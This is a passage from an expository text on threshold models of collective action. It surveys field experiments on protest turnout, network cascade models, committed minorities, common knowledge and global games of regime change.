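If a larger turnout always makes everyone less willing to join, the participation curve slopes downward throughout and meets the diagonal only once, so there is no tipping point or critical mass. Two large groups with nearly the same thresholds also have nearly the same equilibrium, so the best-known result of threshold models no longer holds. These models therefore depend heavily on whether a larger turnout encourages or discourages people from joining, and by the 2010s economists had begun to test this with field experiments.

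### The Hong Kong march

People's expectations and their own plans influence each other, so comparing the two in a survey can't show whether expecting a large turnout makes someone more likely to attend. Cantoni and colleagues therefore changed what people expected.

They studied the pro-democracy march that took place in Hong Kong on 1 July each year. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go. They also asked the students to guess how many others in the study planned to go and how many actually would. About 17% planned to go or thought they were more likely than not to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers 1,234 students who answered all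 three surveys.

The same message raised some students' expectations and lowered others', depending on what they had guessed before.

| | Students who had guessed too low | Students who had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 873 | 361 |
| Effect of message on expected turnout | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Marched, without message | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Marched, with message | 1.4% | 7.3% |

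Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Across both groups, each additional percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points, as in a game of substitutes.

The result is more convincing because the effect ran in opposite directions in the two groups. Some obvious sources of error would also have produced the opposite result. Students might have taken a high figure as a sign that the cause was good, or as a hint that the researchers wanted them to go, but either would have made them more likely to attend.

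But only 37 students in the entire sample marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the message marched, compared with one of the 113 who didn't receive it. If one more person in that smaller group had marched, the estimated effect would have dropped from 6.4 points to 5.5, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Cantoni and his co-authors offer three possible explanations. Students may have thought a respectable turnout would send the government a message, and that their own attendance mattered less if others were going. They may have feared a crackdown, which they believed was more likely at a larger march. They may also have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier at a small march than at one that everybody attends. The evidence for each explanation is only suggestive.

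### Climate strikes and rival protests in Germany

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) used nearly the same design for the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. Young people had led the earlier strikes, and this was the first to which the organisers explicitly invited adults. Of the 1,510 adults surveyed in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, 11% attended the protest in their own city. A random two-thirds of the sample learned what share of respondents in their city planned or were inclined to attend (between 32.5% and 36.7%). This information raised expected turnout by 4.2 points among people who had guessed too low and lowered it by 5.5 points among those who had guessed too high.

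The acts were again substitutes. An increase of one percentage point in expected turnout reduced the average person's probability of attending by 0.67 percentage points. Without the experiment, a larger expected turnout would have seemed to encourage attendance, because people who expected one were slightly more likely to attend. One likely reason is that people who care about the climate tend to assume that others do too.

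If the participation curve has a slope of −0.67, free riding would offset much of a campaign's effect. Suppose a campaign makes another 1% of people willing to attend at the turnout they currently expect. Once people adjust their expectations, final participation rises by 1/(1 + 0.67), or 0.6 points. With a slope of +0.67, it would rise by 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3 points.

In both studies, however, people greatly overestimated turnout. The German respondents expected 26% of the sample to attend when 11% did, and the Hong Kong students expected 14.5% when 3% did, so neither group was at an equilibrium in Schelling's sense. The size of the German effect is also hard to explain as a calculation about influence, because one person makes almost no difference to a march of thousands. People may still feel less needed when they hear that many others are going.

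A third experiment found both effects. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues studied two protests by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and in Erfurt in 2019, along with the left-wing counterprotests. They recruited 1,464 supporters of the two sides through Facebook advertisements. Each person saw a high or low expert forecast of their own side's turnout and, separately, a high or low forecast of the other side's. The forecasts were 5,000 or 10,000 people in Berlin and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt.

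Right-wing supporters who saw the high forecast for their own side were 6.1 percentage points less likely to intend to go than those who saw the low one, while left-wing supporters were 5.8 points more likely. The effects were −0.15 and +0.17 standard deviations on the intention scale. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

These are mostly effects on intentions, which people often don't carry out. The researchers also asked participants to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In Berlin, the effects on sending a photograph were in the same directions as the effects on intentions, although only the left-wing effect was statistically significant.

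Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. The counterprotest in Berlin included a procession with electronic music, and the one in Erfurt had a free pop concert, while the AfD events consisted of speeches. Left-wing supporters were more likely to describe protests as fun, knew more people who had protested, and could expect more approval from the rest of society. A larger crowd makes a street party better but doesn't obviously improve a speech. The researchers regard this explanation as tentative, and four protests are too few to separate the effect of music from other differences between the two sides.

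### Would a first protest be different?

In *Protest Puzzles*, a theoretical response to the Hong Kong experiment, Shadmehr argues that the effect of expected turnout depends on a movement's goal. If the goal is modest, the temptation to free-ride dominates and a larger expected turnout makes people less willing to join, but if the goal is to topple the regime, the need to coordinate dominates and it makes them more willing. On this view, the Hong Kong result is correct but offers little evidence about revolutions.

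Cantoni and colleagues set similar limits on their own finding. They expect people's decisions to participate to be substitutes in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest, and complements in a single uprising that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat. Part of their reasoning concerns the risk of a crackdown. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the police arrest 500 people whenever they break up a march.

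| | March of 10,000 | March of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant government: chance that police break it up | 2% | 30% |
| Tolerant government: each marcher's risk of arrest | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Repressive government: chance that police break it up | 100% | 100% |
| Repressive government: each marcher's risk of arrest | 5% | 1% |

Under the tolerant government, joining the larger march is three times as risky as joining the smaller one, because its size provokes the police. Under the repressive government, the police will come to either march, so joining the larger one is a fifth as risky.

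But a movement's goal can't be the only thing that matters. Neither side in Hager and colleagues' study was about to topple the German government, yet a higher turnout forecast led supporters of one side to stay away and supporters of the other to turn out.

Lower and upper thresholds suggest another limit on the experiments. The Hong Kong students knew that the march would go ahead, and the survey told them that attendance since 2003 had never fallen below 17,000. Almost everyone who wanted safety in numbers could already count on it, so a higher forecast passed few lower thresholds and may have passed some upper ones. In terms of the formula, F had levelled off and G was still rising. The same students might have responded in the opposite way to news that an illegal march would draw 500 people instead of 50.

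An experiment that shifts beliefs about turnout by five or ten points measures the slope of the participation curve over a short stretch. The curve can fall there and still rise steeply at lower levels, as the restaurant's does between 0% and 45%. Cantoni and his co-authors acknowledge that the effect could change sign at a different level of participation, even for the same march. Their result refutes the assumption that larger expected turnout always makes people more willing to protest, but it doesn't show how the first few hundred people decide.

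Jarke-Neuert and colleagues describe two studies that used natural variation instead of an experiment, and both suggest that people are more willing to join when others do. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) compared mobile phone coverage with protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Phones increased mass protest, but only during economic downturns, and the pattern fitted a model in which people are more willing to protest when their neighbours do. González (2020) studied the Chilean school protests of 2011 and found that students were more likely to skip school on national protest days if others in their network did.

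These studies cover larger and riskier protests than a survey experiment could easily reach, but they have more trouble isolating the effect of expected turnout. Cantoni and his co-authors, discussing earlier versions of both studies, object that people also learn from a phone or a politically active classmate when and where to meet and how bad things are. Any of this information could lead someone to protest, even if they would rather leave it to others.

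Turnout may also have different effects on the day and over the following years. In another Hong Kong experiment, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues indirectly paid randomly chosen students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. A large march could therefore discourage some people from joining it and still increase the number who turn out the next year.

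## What changes when people see only some of the others?

People in a crowd pay more attention to some people than to others. Granovetter allowed for this in his 1978 paper with an example in which friends influence a person twice as much as strangers do. In a crowd where 48 people are rioting and 52 are not, someone with a threshold of 50% would stay out if everyone counted the same. But if this person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, counting each friend twice gives 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. If only five of the 20 friends were rioting, the same 48 rioters would count as 53 out of 120, or 44%, and the person would stay out.

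Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated crowds with many different patterns of friendship. The original crowd, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, almost never produced a full riot under these patterns. For most of the settings he tried, the most common outcome was a single rioter. The riot can fail at the first step, because the person with a threshold of 1% has to see one rioter in every 100 people. If this person has 20 friends who don't include the instigator, the instigator counts as one person in 120, or 0.8%, and nobody else joins.

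The altered crowd, which stops at one rioter when everyone counts the same, changed much less. Its riots spread beyond the instigator more often as friends counted for more, but they rarely passed five to ten people. Granovetter could not explain why the effect was largest when people knew about a quarter of the crowd. It is probably partly because people with more friends are more likely to know the instigator, but each friend has less influence on them. If friends count triple, a friend of the instigator who has 20 friends in the crowd sees 3 rioters out of 140, or 2.1%, and joins if their threshold is 2%. With 30 friends, the same person sees 3 out of 160, or 1.9%, and stays out.

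### How one person can set off a whole network

Granovetter's rioters still see everyone, even if they give some people more weight. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) lets each person see only their own contacts and defines the threshold as a share of those contacts. Suppose everyone's threshold is 18%. Someone with five contacts joins as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but someone with six contacts needs two to join first, because one in six is only 16.7%. Watts calls a person with k contacts vulnerable if their threshold is no higher than 1/k, because a single contact can then activate them.

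In his main example, any two people are equally likely to be in contact, and one person starts. If the network is sparse, hardly anyone has two contacts among the first few participants, so at first only vulnerable people join. Whether the cascade spreads far depends on how many new links each link leads to.

Follow one link from a participant to a contact. People with many contacts are at the end of more links, so the chance that this contact has k contacts is k × p_k / z, where p_k is the share of people with k contacts and z is the average number of contacts. If the contact is vulnerable, they join, and the action can travel along their k − 1 other links. Writing v_k for the chance that a person with k contacts is vulnerable, each link leads on average to

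Σ k(k − 1) × v_k × p_k / z

further links, where the sum runs over all values of k. A large cascade is possible if this number is above 1. The slope of the participation curve plays the same role in a fully visible crowd.

For thresholds of 18%, the formula gives these results.

| Average number of contacts | People with five contacts or fewer | Further links per link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
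| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.10 |

Large cascades are possible only if people have between about 1.02 and 5.8 contacts on average. Below that range, nearly everyone would follow a single contact, but most people have too few contacts to pass the action on. Above it, each contact is such a small share of the total that few people respond to just one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives a simpler rule: the average must lie between 1 and 1 divided by the threshold, or between 1 and 5.6 in this case. The spread of a disease has only a lower limit, because extra contacts never protect anyone from infection.

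Between these limits, one person can recruit far more people than in a fully visible crowd. If 10,000 people with thresholds of 18% all watched each other, a single participant would recruit nobody, and the action would need 1,800 participants before it spread. On a random network where people have three contacts on average, one person can bring in about 94% of the population, which is everyone in the main connected part of the network. The vulnerable people join first, and once there are enough of them, people with more contacts see several participants at once and join too.

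Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected people are much more likely than others to start a large one. Near the upper limit, almost every attempt dies out at once, but on rare occasions one spreads through the whole network. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts, Watts recorded a single large cascade, and nothing in the other 999 trials would have led an observer to expect it.

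In finite networks, cascades can sometimes happen outside these limits. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulations with 10,000 people in which one person occasionally set off everyone, even though this was impossible according to the formula. The action jumped from one cluster of vulnerable people to another.

Watts also varied how much people differed in their thresholds and in their numbers of contacts. Greater differences in thresholds made large cascades possible in more networks, much as a wider spread of thresholds can start a riot in a crowd where everyone sees everyone else. Greater differences in numbers of contacts made large cascades possible in fewer networks. People with low thresholds may have many contacts to pass the action on to, but people who are easy to move only because they have few contacts can pass it on to only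 those few.

### Why a long tie can carry news but not a strike

Random networks leave out the fact that a person's friends often know each other. In 1973 Granovetter argued that ties between different social circles matter most for spreading anything, because people within a circle mostly tell each other what they already know. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accepted this for news and disease but not for complex contagions, their term for the spread of behaviour that people adopt only after at least two of their contacts have. A worker may learn about a strike from one acquaintance but want to see two colleagues walk out before joining. Seeing a second colleague walk out can make the strike seem more legitimate as well as safer.

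Their simplest case is a ring in which each person knows the two nearest people on either side. Suppose the ring has 100 people, numbered in order, and everyone has a threshold of two. Persons 1 and 2 go on strike. Person 3 knows both of them and joins in the first round, as does person 100 on the other side. Person 4 then sees persons 2 and 3 on strike and joins, and the strike keeps spreading around the ring by two people per round.

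Suppose one local tie is replaced with a long one, so that person 1 knows person 50 instead of person 3. News of the strike reaches person 50 at once and spreads from there as well, but person 50 has only one striking contact and keeps working. Person 3 has lost one of the two striking contacts they needed, so the strike stops spreading on that side and has to go around the other way. A second replacement can stop it altogether.

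| Ties | Rounds until everyone has heard | Rounds until everyone has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Local ties only | 25 | 49 |
| Person 1 knows person 50 instead of person 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Person 80 also knows person 30 instead of person 82 | 13 | Never: the strike stops at 22 people |

For the strike to cross the ring, persons 1 and 2 would both have to know person 50, and one of them would also have to know person 51. Persons 50 and 51 could then bring in their own neighbours. Centola and Macy call such a set of ties a wide bridge, and random ties almost never fall close enough together to form one. A wide bridge takes three ties for a threshold of two, six for a threshold of three, and a(a + 1)/2 for a threshold of a.

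Centola and Macy found that long ties can speed up or slow the spread of a behaviour, depending on how many there are. They simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours and a threshold of two. Replacing a few local ties with random ones made no difference, replacing more sped up the spread, and replacing still more slowed it. When more than about 10% of the ties were random, the behaviour almost never spread. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%.

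A wide bridge can also cover a long distance. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later chapter, mentions wide bridges between large groups of peers on Facebook. The strike in the ring doesn't cross to person 50 because only one tie leads there, whatever the distance.

### How much does one example count?

The result for the ring depends on person 50 never joining after seeing only one striker. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) kept the threshold of two but gave people with one participating contact a small chance, q, of joining in each round. They compared the ring above with one in which people keep their nearest neighbour on each side but their other two ties are random.

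In a ring of n people, the behaviour takes n/2 rounds to spread through local ties alone. With the random ties, the time grows roughly in proportion to √n/q. Random ties therefore speed up the spread in a large population if q is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 people and 0.1% for a million. In simulations with 1,000 people, they did so once q passed 0.74%.

The behaviour first spreads slowly along the ring in a growing run of participants, because the next person in line eventually joins after seeing one neighbour take part. Each participant also has about two random ties. In a ring of 10,000, a run of 71 people has about 142 random ties, which form about 10,000 pairs. The two ties in each pair have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the same person, so by then, on average, about one distant person has two participating contacts. That person joins and starts a new run elsewhere.

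Eckles and colleagues also simulated the process on real friendship networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from 40 American colleges. People with two participating contacts always joined, and people with one had a 5% chance per round. The behaviour reached 90% of people sooner when 10% of the ties were replaced with random ones. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more ties between friends of friends. Random ties still helped when the researchers cut the 5% chance to 0.1%.

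Centola and Macy had also tried noisy thresholds and found that random ties still hindered the spread. But participants in their version could drop out, and were more likely to when few of their contacts were taking part. In Eckles and colleagues' main model, joining is permanent, which suits a farmer signing up for insurance better than a protester who can go home at any time. Centola and Macy also conceded in a footnote that a few easily moved people could change their result. If everyone has 48 contacts, it takes surprisingly few people who would follow a single contact for behaviour with a threshold of two to spread like news.

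Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, combine both results in one model. Each exposure to a participating contact persuades a person with probability p₁ if they have seen fewer participants than their threshold, and with a higher probability p₂ once they have reached it. Participants influence their contacts for T rounds. Random ties reach more people, while ties within a circle expose the same people to a second participant.

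On a random network, the behaviour can spread through single examples if each participant persuades at least one other person on average. A new participant with k contacts has k − 1 left to persuade, so the condition is

(k − 1) × (1 − (1 − p₁)^T) > 1

With ten contacts each, p₁ must exceed 11% if participants influence others for only one round. If they do so for five rounds, 2.3% is enough.

Wan and colleagues simulated the whole range of values for p₁ and p₂. Clustered networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know each other, spread the behaviour to at least 5% more of the population than random networks in only 22% of combinations, even under the most favourable settings. In the other combinations, random networks did at least as well, or the behaviour hardly spread on either. The 22% is a share of the simulated combinations, and real behaviours may be concentrated in one part of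 the range.

Clustering gave this advantage only when p₂ was at least about 1.9 times p₁. Wan and colleagues write that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. Eckles and colleagues also compared such studies but reported only that the ratios were below five, which allows for more cases where clustering helps.

The two sides' results are now compatible. Clustered networks spread the behaviour better if nobody joins after a single example, as Centola and Macy found, but long ties are usually faster if even a few people do and participants remain visible for a while. It is still unclear how often people join a risky action after seeing only one contact take part. Eckles and colleagues' evidence includes studies of viral marketing and Facebook advertising, where following a friend carries little risk. An illegal strike is probably closer to Centola and Macy's case.

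### More ties can mean fewer participants

If people need a certain number of participating contacts, extra contacts can only make them more likely to join, but if they need a certain share, each extra contact who stays home makes them less likely to join. *Social Networks and Collective Action* (Siegel 2009) uses a model based on shares. Each person has an internal motivation, b, and takes part if b is greater than the share of their contacts who are not taking part. Someone with b = 0.6 joins once more than 40% of their contacts have, and someone with b above 1 is an instigator, who joins even if none of their contacts have.

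Suppose the person with b = 0.6 has two contacts, one of whom is protesting. The share protesting is 50%, so the person joins. If the person also knew two people who were staying home, the share would be 25%, and the person would stay home. Siegel found that extra ties raise participation when people need little urging but can lower it when they need a lot, especially if the extra ties are weak.

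Siegel compared four types of network, modelled on a modern city, a set of villages or cliques, followers grouped around opinion leaders, and a hierarchy. When people's motivations are the same, a rigid hierarchy tends to produce less participation than a city. Leaders who oppose an action can suppress it, but less effectively as their followers become better connected to each other. Siegel warns that researchers who study only successful movements may overestimate how much large networks help, because they never see cases where extra ties discouraged people.

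Siegel also found that the spread of motivations made a large difference. Centola and Macy had reported that their conclusions held when they varied thresholds, but Siegel says they appear to have changed only the average threshold, not the spread.

### When one curve can stand for a whole city

Granovetter's rule predicts the next round using only the share of people taking part. On a network, it also matters where those people are. In the ring of 100 people with thresholds of two, suppose that 20 are taking part.

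| Position of the 20 participants | People who join in the next round |
|---|---|
| All in a row | 2 |
| Scattered at random | About 14 |
| Every fifth person | 0 |

No participation curve can give all three answers for the same 20%. Wiedermann and colleagues worked out the curve for participants scattered at random. Their simulated network has 100,000 people with an average of ten contacts each. Everyone whose choice depends on others has the same threshold, measured as a share of their contacts.

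To simplify, suppose everyone has ten contacts and joins when more than half of them are taking part. If 40% of the population is taking part, each contact has a 40% chance of being a participant, and the chance that at least six of the ten are participants is 16.6%. Repeating this calculation for other levels of participation gives the curve.

| Participation in the population | Share willing to join |
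|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 37.7% |
| 60% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 96.7% |

Because everyone has the same threshold, this curve would be a single step if everyone could see the whole crowd. On the network it is S-shaped because some people happen to have more participants among their contacts. Someone who joins late may be no more reluctant than the rest but know fewer participants, so it is risky to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they join.

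Wiedermann and colleagues' formula, which also allows the number of contacts to vary, matched their simulations well at the start of a cascade and just before its end. In between, it was less accurate for mid-range thresholds because participants had clustered together, so people's contacts were no longer a random sample of the population. The formula covers only random networks, which lack the tight circles of friends that Centola and Macy studied.

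A single curve is a good approximation when everyone sees roughly the same turnout, for example because they are in the same square or hear the total from a broadcaster. It also works if people have many contacts from all over the city. It works badly when people have few contacts, or when their contacts mostly know each other.

Suppose a city has two equal districts, each with the earlier normal distribution of thresholds (mean 0.40, standard deviation 0.20). Participation is at the high equilibrium of 99.9% in one district and the low equilibrium of 3.3% in the other. The city's average is 51.6%, far above the tipping point of 28.8%, so a single curve for the city predicts that nearly everyone will join. If residents see only their own district, participation stays the same in both. If 3% of the people they see are from the other district, participation in the low district rises to only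 about 6%. At 10%, the low district passes its tipping point and nearly everyone joins, as the single curve predicted.

Contact between districts can also end an action. With a mean threshold of 0.60, the two equilibria are 96.7% and 0.1%, and the city's average of 48% is below the tipping point of 71.2%. If the quiet district makes up 3% of what residents of the active district see, participation there stays at about 94%. At 10%, they see too many people staying home, and participation falls until almost nobody takes part. Granovetter expected something similar if too many people moved between separate crowds, and called it a "reverse bandwagon".

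## What carries a group past the tipping point?

In the group whose thresholds have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, participation can settle at 3.3% or at 99.9%, with a tipping point at 28.8%. The thresholds alone don't show which will happen. Critics consider this a serious gap, because a theory that allows both a failed strike and a general one doesn't explain either. In *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, Centola (2013) makes the related argument that theories of critical mass explain why others join once enough people have contributed, but also need to explain how those first contributors come together.

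### Committed starters

Suppose organisers recruit a share p of this group at random, and the recruits promise to keep taking part however few others join. Everyone else still follows their threshold. Because the recruits are a random sample, the thresholds of the remaining people have the same distribution as before, and the participation curve becomes

p + (1 − p)F(x)

To get from zero to nearly full participation, this curve must stay above the diagonal all the way up. At each level of participation x, that requires

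p > (x − F(x)) / (1 − F(x))

| Participation, x | Share willing without recruits, F(x) | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| 17.5% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 22.7% | 3.0% |
| 28.8% | 28.8% | 0% |

Participation is hardest to increase at around 17.5%, where the group needs a committed share of 5.14% to keep growing. With a committed share of 5%, participation stops at 15.3%. With 6%, it reaches 11% in two rounds, takes eight more to reach 19%, and includes nearly everyone after 22 rounds.

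A one-off crowd of the same size has no lasting effect. If 5% of the group turn up once and then go back to following their own thresholds, 4.0% turn up next time, and participation sinks to 3.3%. A one-off crowd has to exceed 28.8% of the group for participation to keep growing. A committed minority can be much smaller because its members are still there when the people they attract arrive, and together they attract more. The minority only has to stay committed until participation passes the tipping point. With 6% committed, this happens in the 17th round, and participation would then keep growing even if the 6% went back to their own thresholds. If they did so after the tenth round, participation would collapse.

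The number of recruits needed also depends heavily on who commits. If all the recruits would otherwise have joined late, 4.5% of the group is enough. If the organisers recruit the keenest people after the instigators, they need 26.5%, because those people would have joined next anyway. Together with the 2.3% who are instigators, these recruits make up 28.8% of the group, so the organisers gain nothing over a one-off crowd.

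In an extreme example from Heal and Kunreuther (2010), ten people are numbered from 1 to 10. Each gets 0.91 points times their number for staying out, or one point for every other participant if they join. Person 1 therefore needs to see one other participant, person 2 needs two, and so on up to person 9, who needs nine. Person 10 would need more than nine and never joins voluntarily. If person 5 commits, the first four follow and the action stops at five people. If person 10 commits, everyone joins. But the most useful recruit is also the hardest to get, because person 10 is the only one who ends up worse off, with 9 points instead of 9.1.

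The committed share that a group needs depends on its thresholds. If the thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.20, the group needs 0.6% when the mean threshold is 0.36 and 16.8% when the mean is 0.50. *Creating Critical Mass*, a summary of laboratory research on committed minorities, reports that a popular physics model predicts 10%, but neither that figure nor any other can hold for every group.

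Historical cases may also make committed minorities look more effective than they are. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a vanguard that uses violence to show people how many others oppose the government. The vanguard depends on the population for recruits, supplies and hiding places, so it can't carry out many attacks without support. In this model, an active vanguard emerges only in societies where people are already prepared to revolt if the signs are good enough. Such societies are more likely to have revolutions even without a vanguard, so finding vanguards and uprisings together is weak evidence that vanguards cause uprisings.

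### Changing who belongs to the group

Leaders can also move the participation curve by expelling people from the group. *Threshold Models* describes a group that settles at two-thirds participation, in which expelling the people who would never join brings in everyone else. Expelling the keenest people has the opposite effect, as the table shows for a group of 4,800.

| | Nobody removed | Remove everyone who would never join | Remove everyone with a threshold below 50% |
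|---|---|---|---|
| People left | 4,800 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Taking part just after the removal | 3,200 (67%) | 3,200 (76%) | 500 (24%) |
| Taking part in the end | 3,200 (67%) | 4,200 (100%) | 0 |

The original participation curve is F(x) = (5/8)x + 1/4. Removing the eighth of the group who never join and dividing by 7/8 gives (5/7)x + 2/7, which meets the diagonal only at 100%. In the last column, 500 participants remain, but each will take part only if at least half the group does. Only 24% are taking part, so they all stop.

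The chapter suggests that some political and religious movements exclude half-hearted followers for the first reason. A teacher relies on the second when sending the most disruptive children to the principal's office, and the Soviet Union presumably did too when it exiled dissidents to Siberia.

A government could get this result by removing only the 1,200 people who always take part, instead of 2,700. At first, 2,000 of the remaining 3,600 would still participate, but participation would then fall by a sixth in every round until nobody took part.

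Removals work differently in the group with three crossings. To eliminate its low equilibrium, organisers would have to expel the most reluctant third of the group, but they could get the same result by persuading just over 5% to commit. For a government, timing matters most. Nobody acts if it removes the 2.3% who are instigators before anything has started, but removing them after participation has reached 99.9% changes almost nothing, because the others are now responding to each other.

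All of this assumes that thresholds are shares of the group. If people want to see a certain number of others take part, expelling those who stay home has no effect on anyone else. Expelling people may also change the thresholds of those who remain, by frightening or angering them.

### Knowing that others know

If everyone in the group with three crossings expected 30% turnout, the group would pass its tipping point without any committed starters. But it is hard to get everyone to expect this at the same time. Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that besides receiving the same message, people have to know that the others received it, know that the others know this, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

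In his example, two colleagues are standing far apart on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to both of them to get off and come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does, so each has a threshold of one. Suppose both hear the invitation. If the first can't see whether the second heard it, the first stays on the bus. Now suppose the first sees the second look up, but can't tell whether the second has seen the first. The second may then stay on, not knowing whether the first heard. The first can foresee this, so both stay on the bus even though they want to go.

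The same problem can stop a group in which everyone knows several willing people. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe) models people who learn each other's thresholds only through their social ties. Suppose that four people will each join only if they are sure that two others will. If they are connected in a square, Ann knows the thresholds of her neighbours, Bob and Dee, but not that of Cal, who is opposite her. Ann, Bob and Dee would be enough. But Bob doesn't know Dee's threshold, and for all Ann knows, Cal is unwilling. In that case Bob would know of only one other willing person, Ann, and would stay home, so she can't count on him. Everyone else reasons the same way, and nobody acts.

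The four ties can be rearranged so that Ann, Bob and Cal all know each other and Dee knows only Cal. The three friends then know each other's thresholds, and each knows that the other two know them as well, so all three can join. News travels more slowly through tightly knit circles, but their members know more about what the others know. This advantage has nothing to do with how often people see an example.

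Chwe also argues that the usual bandwagon models exaggerate how fragile collective action is. Granovetter's altered crowd stopped at one rioter because nobody had a threshold of 1. But if each of the two people with a threshold of 2 knows the other's threshold, and knows that the other knows theirs, they can step forward together. Each then sees two others rioting, and the riot grows to 100. A gap in the thresholds is therefore much less of an obstacle when people can plan together instead of only reacting.

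Larger groups need some other way to create common knowledge, and Chwe argues that many public rituals, rallies and media events do this. People who sit facing each other in a circle can see that everyone else is paying attention. Someone who hears a speaker repeat a phrase knows that others have probably heard it too. Advertisers use the same effect. Most Super Bowl commercials are for products that people want more if others buy them, and companies pay more per viewer to advertise on popular television programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching. Censors also tend to be hardest on public communication, which would make sense if they feared what people learn about each other as well as about the government.

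Private conversation is a less reliable substitute. In *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, Barbera and Jackson (2019) find that potential rebels can become either more or less likely to succeed when they talk to the people around them. People tend to meet others who share their preferences, which limits how much they learn about everyone else.

Common knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will act. If only 20% of the people at a public meeting raise their hands for a strike, everyone sees that it lacks the support to succeed, and knows that everyone else sees this too. Even a promising show of hands only makes a successful strike possible, because people must still expect each other to go through with it.

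### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional pledge commits people to act only if enough others sign. It removes the danger of going first, as did the money-back agreement among homeowners trying to save their school.

Suppose organisers in the group with three crossings circulate a pledge that takes effect once a share x of the group has signed, and each person signs if x is at least as high as their threshold. The share willing to sign is then F(x), and the pledge succeeds if F(x) is at least x. With a target of 20%, only 15.9% sign and the pledge lapses, but with a target of 50%, 69.1% sign and it takes effect. The higher target is easier to reach because more people are willing to join when they know that half the group will take part. A target of 100% would fail, however, because 0.13% of this group will never join.

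Signers have good reason to keep a pledge like this because, once it takes effect, participation is above their thresholds and they want to take part anyway. Players in the small hockey league would not have this reason, since each does better without a helmet whatever the others do.

Medina (2011), in *El concepto de equilibrios múltiples en ciencias sociales*, gives an example based on research by Gerry Mackie. Families in imperial China bound their daughters' feet as a mark of status, and a family that stopped on its own risked its daughter's chances of marriage. In the early twentieth century, reform societies organised pacts in which families promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to marry their sons to women with unbound feet. The pacts provided potential husbands for the daughters and led people to expect change. Once enough families had joined, others found it easier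 to abandon the practice too.

A pledge has to reach people before the authorities get to the signers. Signing a list of prospective strikers may be nearly as risky as striking, in which case people will also have a threshold for signing.

### When everyone has slightly different information

In the models so far, people are uncertain about each other but know what it takes to succeed. Economists have found that adding a little private uncertainty about what it takes to succeed can leave only one possible outcome. They call these models global games.

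Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, begin with a simple version in which everyone decides at the same time whether to join a revolt. Joining costs c, a number between 0 and 1, and brings a benefit of 1 if the regime falls. Participants therefore get 1 − c if the revolt succeeds and −c if it fails. People who stay home get 0, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least c. The regime falls if the share of people who join is at least its strength, θ (theta).

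If everyone knows that θ is 0.5, there are two stable outcomes. Either everyone joins or nobody does, depending on whether they expect the others to join.

Suppose instead that each person has only a private estimate of θ. The estimates are correct on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. People join if their estimate is no higher than some cut-off k. When the regime's true strength is θ, the share who join is Φ((k − θ)/s). A stronger regime faces fewer opponents, so at some strength θ* just enough people join to bring it down:

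Φ((k − θ*)/s) = θ*

Someone whose estimate is exactly k must be indifferent between joining and staying home. For that person, the chance that the regime is weak enough to fall must equal the cost:

Φ((θ* − k)/s) = c

The normal curve is symmetrical, so the left-hand sides of these two equations add up to 1. The right-hand sides must as well, which gives

θ* = 1 − c

The regime falls if its strength is below 1 minus the cost of joining. With a cost of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it falls if its strength is below 0.6, and people join if they estimate its strength to be below about 0.613.

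| Regime's true strength | Share who join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | Falls |
| 0.55 | 89% | Falls |
| 0.65 | 23% | Survives |
| 0.70 | 4% | Survives |

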